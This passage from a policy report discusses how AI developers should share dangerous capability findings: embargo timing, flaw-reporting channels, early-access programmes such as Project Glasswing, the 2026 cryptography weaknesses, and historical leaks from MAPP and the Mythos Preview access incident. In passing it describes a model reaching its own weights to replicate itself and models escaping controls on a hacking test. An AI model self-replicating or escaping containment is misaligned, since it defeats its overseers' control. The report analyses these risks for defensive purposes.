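After 30 days, Alder has safeguards in place and has closed the route that the model used to reach its weights. Ending the embargo then would be premature, because Alder's rivals may not have finished testing their own models. Tying the end of the embargo to patching does not help much either. The best reason to keep waiting is that the cloud companies need time to learn what an unauthorised copy looks like on their machines and to rehearse shutting one down.

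It is also the easiest reason to abuse. A cloud company can always ask for another month, and Alder may welcome any delay that spares it bad publicity before a release. The coordinator should therefore judge readiness itself and set a final date in advance, as CERT/CC does. It could reasonably publish the bare claim after 90 days or on the day Alder releases the model, whichever comes first. Ninety days is a guess. It is shorter than the cautious four-month estimate for hacking, but nobody has published a similar estimate for replication against defended networks. The coordinator could allow one extension if the cloud companies named a specific defence they needed time to finish, much as CERT/CC allows more time for changes to a technical standard. It should publish early if someone broke the embargo or if a copy appeared outside a test.

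The complete record of a successful run should stay private even after the embargo on the claim ends. If an open-weight developer releases a comparable model in the fourth month, hiding that replication is possible no longer serves a purpose. The embargo on that claim should then end, and the coordinator should give more cloud companies the warning signs they need. But the release would also make Alder's record, like an elicitation method, more useful to an attacker.

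### Channels for reporting AI flaws

*FLARE-AI* (2026), which builds on work by Longpre and colleagues in 2025, defines a flaw in an AI system broadly as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It reports that even experienced researchers struggle to find out where to report flaws. Companies do not normally pass on the reports they receive, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models has to contact each developer separately.

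*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a suggestion by Longpre and colleagues for a disclosure centre that would sort reports by tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Reports would follow a standard template, and researchers who kept to agreed rules would have legal protection.

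With tags, Alder would no longer have to guess who needs a report. They suit jailbreaks especially well, because the same technique often works on several companies' models. But distributing a complete attack transcript automatically would be dangerous. The centre would have to vet subscribers to the most sensitive tags, or send them only a summary and let Alder approve requests for more. The definition of a flaw also fits capability findings poorly. Outsiders who trick a public model into attacking a network violate its developer's policy, but Alder's own testers violate no policy when they ask an unreleased model to do the same thing. Rivals and governments may still need to know about the finding.

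### Overload and a single point of failure

A coordinator can easily run short of staff, as CERT/CC's right to decline valid reports shows. O'Brien and colleagues cited the American hotline for reports of online child abuse as a warning of this danger. If the law defined a dangerous capability vaguely, companies might report everything to avoid liability, and the urgent cases would be hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues suggested standard forms and electronic signatures that would move reports from known evaluators to the front of the queue.

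These measures help with the volume of reports but don't reduce the work that each serious one requires. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) makes the same point about software, where a model can produce candidate attacks at machine speed but maintainers still have to recreate the conditions, establish whether the flaw is exploitable and decide who should receive the details. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more cases that involve several organisations, as people use AI to examine the same widely used code. Capability reports would be rarer than software reports, but checking one may require access to an unreleased model and a large computing budget. A coordinator with 15 staff would have to leave most of that work to CAISI or a similar body.

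One response to overload is to leave more decisions to the people closest to the problem. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage OpenAI plan for software flaws found by AI, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This makes sense for flaws because maintainers know who uses their code. It would work badly for capabilities because the developer would make that decision, and it may want its competitors and regulators to be told last.

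A single coordinator also concentrates the risk of theft, because anyone who broke into its systems would find a list of the most dangerous abilities of every leading model, and perhaps instructions for reproducing them. Companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they already feared leaks from government. The coordinator could also lose political support, as the 2023 reporting system did when a new president revoked the order behind it.

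O'Brien and colleagues answered part of this objection by describing their coordinator as a minimum, so developers could still warn one another through the FMF or call an agency they already trusted. They also advised the coordinator to collect only what it needed to route a report. Alder would then send the claim, the scores and a list of the material it holds, and keep the transcripts and tools on its own computers until a particular defender needs them. A thief would get much less from the coordinator, and Alder could still warn its rivals directly if the office closed.

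## Early access for selected defenders

A developer can help defenders by letting selected organisations use a model before anyone else, or by telling them about flaws it has found in their software, so that they can make repairs before attackers get an equally capable model. Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This help is more direct than a coordinator's report, which leaves defenders to work out how to respond.

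Suppose Alder gives Brook access to its model instead of a report on one flaw. Brook can use the model to search private code that Alder has never seen, and search again after each repair. Alder keeps the model on its own servers or a cloud provider's, so it can record what Brook asks for and cut off access if someone misuses it. Alder could not take back a report. But the model can find flaws in other companies' software as well as Brook's, so Alder has to trust Brook much more than if it had only described a flaw in Brook's program.

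Alder would probably start with organisations whose software many others depend on, after checking their identity and security. A contract would say which employees may use the model, which systems they may test and what they must do if they find a flaw in someone else's product. Alder could admit more organisations as it saw how the first group behaved, and open the model to the public once its safeguards could block most attacks.

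### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners. They are three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), four makers of devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic gave no scoring system for choosing the partners, but explained that their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

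Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Fortune (2026) reported that partners could use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with the wider industry. The commitment to share was loose, since partners would exchange information only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised its own public report within 90 days. The announcement does not give the terms of the partners' contract, so outsiders can't tell what a partner must do with a flaw it finds in a competitor's product.

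Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and volunteer maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details for flaws that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Readers cannot recover the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. Alder could likewise publish a hash of a replication result on the day it got the result, so that outsiders could later check how long it had waited before warning anyone.

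Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the first 50 or so, provided they met Anthropic's security requirements. A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This first public release came only nine weeks after Anthropic first announced Project Glasswing. Claude Mythos 5, the counterpart to Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, remained restricted. The US government then forced both models offline for part of June.

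In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Approved teams get models that block fewer of their requests, and existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. By then, Anthropic was relying more on applications and less on partners it had picked.

### What the partners achieved

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's early discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had repaired both flaws before Anthropic described them.

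Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice. This matters for early access because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. If the jump was mostly in exploitation, Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model, but its partners may have gained less from having it first than the count of 10,000 suggests. They still benefited from working exploits, which can show that a suspected flaw is real and needs urgent repair.

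Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent of that total had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not yet show. The partners found their 10,000 flaws by scanning their own code, so dividing the ledger's fixes by that number would not give a repair rate. Even so, the ledger is strong evidence that early access can produce reports faster than people can deal with them. A longer head start would help only if more of the work went into repairs.

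### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI expanded a rival programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, a week after the Glasswing announcement. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. The table compares the two programmes as they stood in April.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
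|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 50 organisations | Planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams |
| Selection | Anthropic chose organisations with critical software | Applicants prove their identity and meet set criteria |
| Strongest model | Mythos Preview, which the public could not use | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests |
| Work allowed | Finding and fixing flaws in important systems | Security education, defensive programming and responsible research on flaws |
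| Credits | Up to $100 million | $10 million |

OpenAI still requires trusted users to follow its ordinary terms, which forbid stealing data, creating or spreading malicious software, and testing systems without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wants objective criteria to decide who gets access, so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber itself first to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

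A volunteer who maintains one useful program has a better chance of access under this approach because she can apply, rather than having to be prominent enough for Anthropic to notice her. But an identity check cannot show what she will do with the model. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for business customers and security practitioners under the programme's newer name, OpenAI asks for identification and details of the applicant's work. It acknowledges there that these measures will not prevent all misuse, and combines them with its other safeguards.

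The two companies' methods have since become more alike, and both now typically offer a public version with safeguards and a less restricted one for verified defenders. OpenAI had called Anthropic's restriction "fear-based marketing" before OpenAI limited access to its own hacking model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. In September, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but initially reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

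### The 2026 cryptography findings

Later in the year, developers found weaknesses that no single software company could repair. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is used in almost every connected device, and replacing a weak method can take years.

Before publishing its first findings, Anthropic told the affected designers and then sent advance copies to the US government and industry. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on an outdated form of RSA encryption cheaper, but the longer keys in modern use remained secure (Kovacs,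 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

Other discoveries stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so.

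By late November rumours were spreading that an AI company had broken the modern form of RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency announced on 30 November that its experts were examining the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The announcement suggests that officials in an allied country knew much less than their American counterparts, although someone may have briefed the agency.

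On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The audience may explain part of the difference. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA was urging operators of the government's most sensitive networks to hurry. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) found that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

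The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. He wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

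In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause. The companies are withholding their methods, which is easy to justify, but also the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. Publishing a hash at the time of each discovery would have let outsiders check this later.

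Unlike most capability findings, this one came with a general remedy. NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the two companies wrote that the weaknesses do not affect it. A bank can therefore switch to the new methods without learning what is wrong with the old ones. The companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. The months of secrecy kept the details from attackers but also delayed other organisations in starting the same work.

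### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing the research that produces them. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when defenders need time to assess and respond to a weakness. But she argues that people trust cryptographic methods because experts have spent decades openly trying to break them. If AI companies stop looking for weaknesses, adversaries can still find them, and mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies.

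The joint findings support Goldwasser, since two competitors discovered weaknesses independently within a few months. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Her argument is weaker on theft, because a rival could steal a better attack from the research team that found it instead of repeating the work. Confining the most dangerous research to a small, well-guarded team would reduce that risk without stopping the research, provided that the team included independent cryptographers who could check the results.

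In November, 21 of those cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess advances in code-breaking (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The group will also advise on disclosure and on telling those affected, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. It could help explain the scale of a danger whose details have to stay private, which officials did badly in December.

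The timing may also help defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that AI was becoming good at code-breaking at an ideal moment, because the world was already replacing its older cryptographic methods and could test the new ones before relying on them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Who is left out

Small operators have the least time and the fewest staff. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Most small hospitals could do little with Mythos Preview if they had it. They benefit when the makers of their software use it, but only after someone installs the resulting fixes, so help with updates is worth more to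 them than access.

Volunteer maintainers have a stronger complaint, because they have to fix the flaws that other people's models find. Anthropic's credits for using the model were worth up to 25 times its cash donations to open-source organisations. Credits help people find more flaws, but a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports needs paid time to check the reports and fix the flaws. Developers could require recipients to confirm each flaw and propose a fix before reporting it to a volunteer.

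Other countries depend heavily on decisions made in the United States. All eleven launch partners are based there, and Anthropic argued in the announcement that the new hacking abilities gave the US and its allies another reason to stay ahead in AI. The partners' fixes protect foreign users too, but a hospital in Brazil may run local software that no partner has reason to examine. A national CERT could nominate the most important local software makers for access, so that Anthropic would not have to vet every applicant itself.

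Recipients also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could improve their security services with a model that smaller competitors could not buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use it and offer it to other participants through their cloud services. These three companies also develop AI models, so they saw what a competitor's strongest model could do, but Anthropic did not name their rivals OpenAI and Meta as launch partners. Published selection criteria and a fixed end date would limit the advantage. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Such a body would have less reason to favour a developer's customers.

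The usual objection to wider access, that it would arm attackers, is persuasive for a model without safeguards. Every new recipient adds employees and accounts that a criminal could exploit, and Epoch AI's review found the clearest gains in the ability attackers want. But the objection does not justify withholding repairs, confirmed bug reports or a safeguarded model from people outside the first group. It also weakens with time. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so a maintainer who still could not get Mythos 5 might face attackers using a comparable model.

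### Early access for replication findings

Early access works for hacking capabilities because partners can use it to find and repair flaws. A finding that a model can replicate itself identifies few flaws to repair, and repairing them closes only some of the routes the model could use. Cloud companies also have no ready-made replacement to install, unlike users of weak encryption.

They could still use early access to practise. Alder could run its model in a sealed-off copy of a cloud company's network while the company's staff tried to notice and stop the copying. The model could copy a publicly available model instead of its own weights, as in Palisade's experiment. The staff would learn which signs appeared first, such as an unexpected transfer of a very large file or a customer account suddenly renting many machines, and how long it took to shut down every copy.

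The exercise would carry its own risk. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal hacking test. Alder should therefore run the exercise on machines with no internet connection, and keep the number of participants small until the isolation has withstood repeated attempts to break it.

Selecting only a few recipients would also do more harm here than in Glasswing, where every Apple customer can install the software Apple repairs. If Amazon learns to recognise an unauthorised copy, that protects only Amazon's machines, and a model could still rent space from a smaller company that nobody invited. The first participants would have to turn what they learned into detection rules and pass them to smaller providers within weeks. They should share those rules privately, since anyone planning to release a replicating model could use them to avoid detection. If models learn to spread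 across household devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect, cloud companies would no longer be the main defenders, and Alder would need to involve internet providers and operating system makers.

Alder could measure progress by how many copies the defenders found in each exercise and how quickly they shut those copies down. It could widen access to the model once several providers had repeatedly stopped every copy, and delay the release if they could not.

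## Leaks from restricted networks

Embargoes, early access and labels that restrict sharing all fail if a recipient passes the information on. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, has one of the longest public records of such leaks. Microsoft releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Before MAPP, attackers and security companies waited for that day and then raced to work out the flaws from the patches, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in April 2021.

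MAPP gives the security companies technical details in advance, sometimes with proof-of-concept code, a short program that triggers the flaw. The companies use this material to protect customers who have not yet installed the patch. Each partner signs a non-disclosure agreement. By 2025 there were about 100 partners, and the public record contained one confirmed leak and two suspected ones.

### The Microsoft cases

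In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later, Microsoft learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. It had been posted on a Chinese-language forum, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*. Yunsun Wee, a director at Microsoft, wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what the company had sent its partners.

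Some people first suspected Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, or HP's Zero Day Initiative, which had bought it from him, of leaking the code. Both denied it (Network Computing, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*). Auriemma had kept his own code private after the patch because he wanted to see who would work out an attack first. He inferred from the timing that the leak came after Microsoft sent the code to its partners (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Partner May Have Leaked Windows Exploit*, 2012). In May, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, *MAPP Update*, 2012). Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak.

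The second case concerned Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server software. The security firm DEVCORE reported flaws in it on 5 January 2021, and another firm later traced attacks back to 3 January, according to a timeline by KrebsOnSecurity (2021). Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about the flaws around 18 February. On 23 February it sent some partners proof-of-concept code, SecurityWeek reported. Three days later, the targeted campaign began turning into indiscriminate attacks on vulnerable servers worldwide. Microsoft released the patch on 2 March, a week early, but the attackers compromised more than 60,000 e-mail systems.

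A leak from MAPP cannot explain the January attacks, because Microsoft had not yet told its partners about the flaws. It could explain the surge in late February, but the public evidence does not establish whether it does. The security researcher Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2021), thought the attackers might instead have guessed that a patch was coming and used the flaws widely while they still worked. Microsoft's investigation focused on at least two Chinese companies. Microsoft told reporters it had seen "no indications" of a leak by its own staff, according to Gizmodo.

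The third case concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates an attack on SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft notifies MAPP partners of the flaws |
| 7 July | Attackers make the first known attempts to exploit them |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch that fixes them only partly |
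| 18 July | Security researchers see large-scale attacks |
| 20 July | Microsoft issues an emergency update |

Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the early attempts to three groups based in China, two of them working for the state. The notification dates come from Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, by then part of the security company Trend Micro. He thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the notices to build the attack (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, 2025). Experts told The Wire China that it was unusual for several groups to have attacked at once (*Microsoft's Hacking Headache*, 2025).

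The dates fit a leak, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because Microsoft always notifies partners shortly before a patch. Any attack in the last few days before a patch will therefore follow a notice. Childs also had a reason to look for a source other than the May contest, since Trend Micro ran it.

That contest is the main rival explanation. Every attacker who followed it learned that someone could break into SharePoint, and had about seven weeks to find out how. They would have had to do much of the work themselves, because the first attempts came before anyone had published technical details (Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*). Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable thought this was possible, noting that another researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini model (Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak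 Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*).

Because the patch was incomplete, customers who installed it on 8 July were still exposed when the large-scale attacks began, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. But this cannot explain how attackers knew about the flaws on 7 July. A leak remains the simplest explanation, but Microsoft has not confirmed one. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in August 2025 that there were "multiple working theories".

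### Microsoft's remedy

Microsoft responded by limiting what it sends to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the state. These partners now receive a general written description without proof-of-concept code. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that the description would arrive at the same time as the patch. Under the programme's current rules, published by Microsoft, it arrives six hours before the patch. Other partners get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones that share their own threat data get it five days ahead.

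China is the most important of these countries. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes rules from 2021 that require companies doing business there to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The ministry shares the reports with a national response team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese companies in MAPP also had agreements to supply flaws to a database run by the security ministry.

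Under the six-hour rule, a Chinese partner can wait until the patch is public to report a vulnerability and still meet its legal deadline. It can also report sooner, but Microsoft has given it less to report. The rule would not have been aimed at the DPTech leak, which happened nine years before China adopted its regulations.

Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs as partners. Expelling the Chinese companies would have removed members that protect many of its customers in China, and Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that their membership gives the United States a better view of what China can do. Basing the limit on a legal duty and not on nationality seems right, because a company under that duty cannot reliably promise secrecy. But the limit does not cover informal pressure, and a former MAPP member told Bloomberg that many partners, from various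 countries, probably have at least informal ties to their own governments' security services.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in computer processors that could let an attacker take data from other customers of the same cloud service. A Google researcher identified them in June 2017, and Google notified Intel that month. Intel planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Until then, Intel worked on repairs with a small group of large companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, the British chip designer ARM and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

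Intel did not tell the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news on 3 January, and the NSA did not know either, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, said it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with the Chinese companies. Researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

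The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre ended six days early. The British technology site The Register wrote about the flaws on 2 January, and by the next day the news had spread so widely that Intel brought its announcement forward. Intel said it had meant to brief the government before 9 January but ran out of time. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that companies told Congress Intel had not informed US-CERT until the flaws became public, six months after Google notified Intel.

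This embargo was a success by the usual measure, since the secret held for about six months and most of the largest cloud companies had protected their customers. Smaller cloud companies had not, and an executive at one of them, Joyent, complained that others had a six-month head start while his own staff were "scrambling". The Department of Homeland Security's response team first linked to an advisory that called replacing the processor the only full remedy, and later told users to install patches instead. Public authorities will be unprepared for an early leak if the embargo plan is to inform them only in the last week.

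### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-documented case at an AI developer involved a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. A small group that collects information about unreleased AI models gained access to it on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Its members met in a private Discord channel. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

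One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier addresses, using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models (Fortune, 2026). The group kept using the model for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

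According to the headline of Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026), the group obtained the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did. Anthropic had selected its partners carefully, but the group bypassed them by using a contractor's access and a predictable address. A developer could make a guessed address useless by checking each user's identity on every request, but it would still have to trust its contractors.

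Once Anthropic knew about the group, it could at least cut off their access, but it could not have recalled a leaked transcript. Publicly reported leaks of evaluation results are harder to find.

### How secrets get out

These cases involve several different routes, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

| Route | Known or possible example | What it could look like for a capability finding |
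|---|---|---|
| Insider | DPTech breached its agreement with Microsoft in 2012 | A tester at a rival passes Alder's elicitation method to a friend at another company |
| Compelled disclosure to a state | China's reporting rules apply to some MAPP partners | An official orders a cloud company to hand over Alder's warning |
| Compromised recipient | Data stolen from Mercor helped outsiders find Mythos Preview | Hackers break into an evaluator and copy its transcripts |
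| Inference from defensive activity | Attackers study new patches to find the flaws they repair | An observer sees several cloud companies start looking for copied model weights |

The Mythos case combined the first and third routes. Inference is the hardest route to prevent, because a warning is useful only if defenders act on it, and other people can see them act. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, in which a model built attacks from published fixes, suggests that inference is becoming easier. Alder's recipients could hide some of the signs by introducing new checks as part of a routine update.

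### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking a finding during its embargo, and that the risks are independent, so that one leak makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the secret is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak is 11 percent with 6 recipients, the size of the Frontier Model Forum, and 64 percent with 50, roughly the size of Project Glasswing at its launch. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the leak rate for capability findings, and 2 percent may be far too high or too low.

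MAPP provides a rough comparison. Between 2008 and 2025, Microsoft sent about 200 monthly rounds of notices to around 80 partners, or some 16,000 deliveries. There were three leaks, including two that are only suspected, which is about 0.02 percent of deliveries. At that rate, a finding sent to 50 recipients would have about a 1 percent chance of leaking. The true risk is probably higher for a report that a model can take over corporate networks, because few monthly notices are as tempting and because the count would miss any notice that an intelligence service obtained quietly.

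Real risks are also correlated, because many recipients may use the same contractor, email software or cloud company, and a single break-in there could expose them all. Suppose half of each recipient's 2 percent risk comes from a shared supplier and half from its own staff and systems. The chance of at least one leak among 50 recipients then falls from 64 to about 40 percent, because some of the leaks would happen together. The benefit to the developer is smaller than that drop, since a break-in at the supplier could give an attacker every recipient's material. Removing recipients would not reduce that part of the risk unless the developer removed everyone who used the supplier.

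A single high-risk recipient can raise the chance of a leak more than several low-risk ones. If five recipients each have a 2 percent risk of leaking and a sixth has a 50 percent risk because of a reporting law, the chance of a leak is 55 percent. Without the sixth, it is just under 10 percent. A developer should therefore spend more effort on finding its riskiest recipient than on cutting recipients without regard to risk. Microsoft's remedy takes this approach by reducing what the riskiest partners receive and leaving the rest of the programme unchanged.

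### Testing the countermeasures

Inviting fewer recipients reduces the number of people who can leak, but the Exchange case shows that even a small group is not always safe. Microsoft gave the earliest warning to its most trusted partners, and its investigators later looked for the leak among them. Restricting warnings can also hurt those left out, as it did with Spectre and Meltdown. For a hacking finding, Alder could first warn only the rivals and testers who need to run the evaluation, then tell hospitals once it has advice for them. A replication finding needs to reach a wider group from the start, including smaller cloud companies.

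Giving less detail limits what can leak by any route, but it also makes the warning less useful. MAPP partners use proof-of-concept code to test whether their protections work, so those that receive only a description may protect their customers less well. Attackers are also getting better at working out missing details. If a model can help someone reconstruct the SharePoint attack, a vague description of a flaw may be enough to start from. Elicitation methods may be harder to reconstruct than software flaws, because a description such as "we gave the model extra tools" leaves a very large number of possibilities to try.

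A shorter embargo gives each recipient less time to leak. In the illustration with 50 independent recipients, suppose each recipient's 2 percent chance of leaking covers six months and the risk is constant over time. Cutting the embargo to three months would lower the chance of at least one leak from 64 to 40 percent, and cutting it to one month would lower it to about 15 percent. The benefit would be smaller if most leaks happen in the first few days, when more people are reading the material for the first time. MAPP's six-hour notice is too short for capability findings, because rivals would need weeks to repeat a difficult evaluation and cloud companies might need longer to learn to detect a copy.

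Individually marked copies could help Alder trace a leak. Microsoft has used such marks, which Bloomberg described as digital breadcrumbs hidden in pieces of code. Alder could give each recipient a transcript with slightly different file names or harmless comments, and record who received which version. If a copy appeared online, Alder would know which recipient to investigate first. Alder should not vary the scores or the steps of the test, because recipients would be working from false results.

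Marks work only if Alder sees the leaked copy. In 2012 Microsoft could compare public code with its own. In 2025 investigators could study the attacks, but attackers who learn from a document don't need to publish it. A government that received a marked transcript would keep it secret, and anyone could remove most marks by rewriting the text. A mark may also point to an innocent company whose copy was stolen by hackers. Marked copies are therefore a reasonable deterrent to careless or disloyal employees but offer little protection against spies.

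The best way to share a capability finding is probably to give the full group the claim, keep the transcripts and methods on Alder's own computers, and let named testers view them there. Alder would then have a record of who opened what. Testers could still remember or photograph what they saw, but hackers who broke into a recipient's systems would find much less.

### When one sentence leaks

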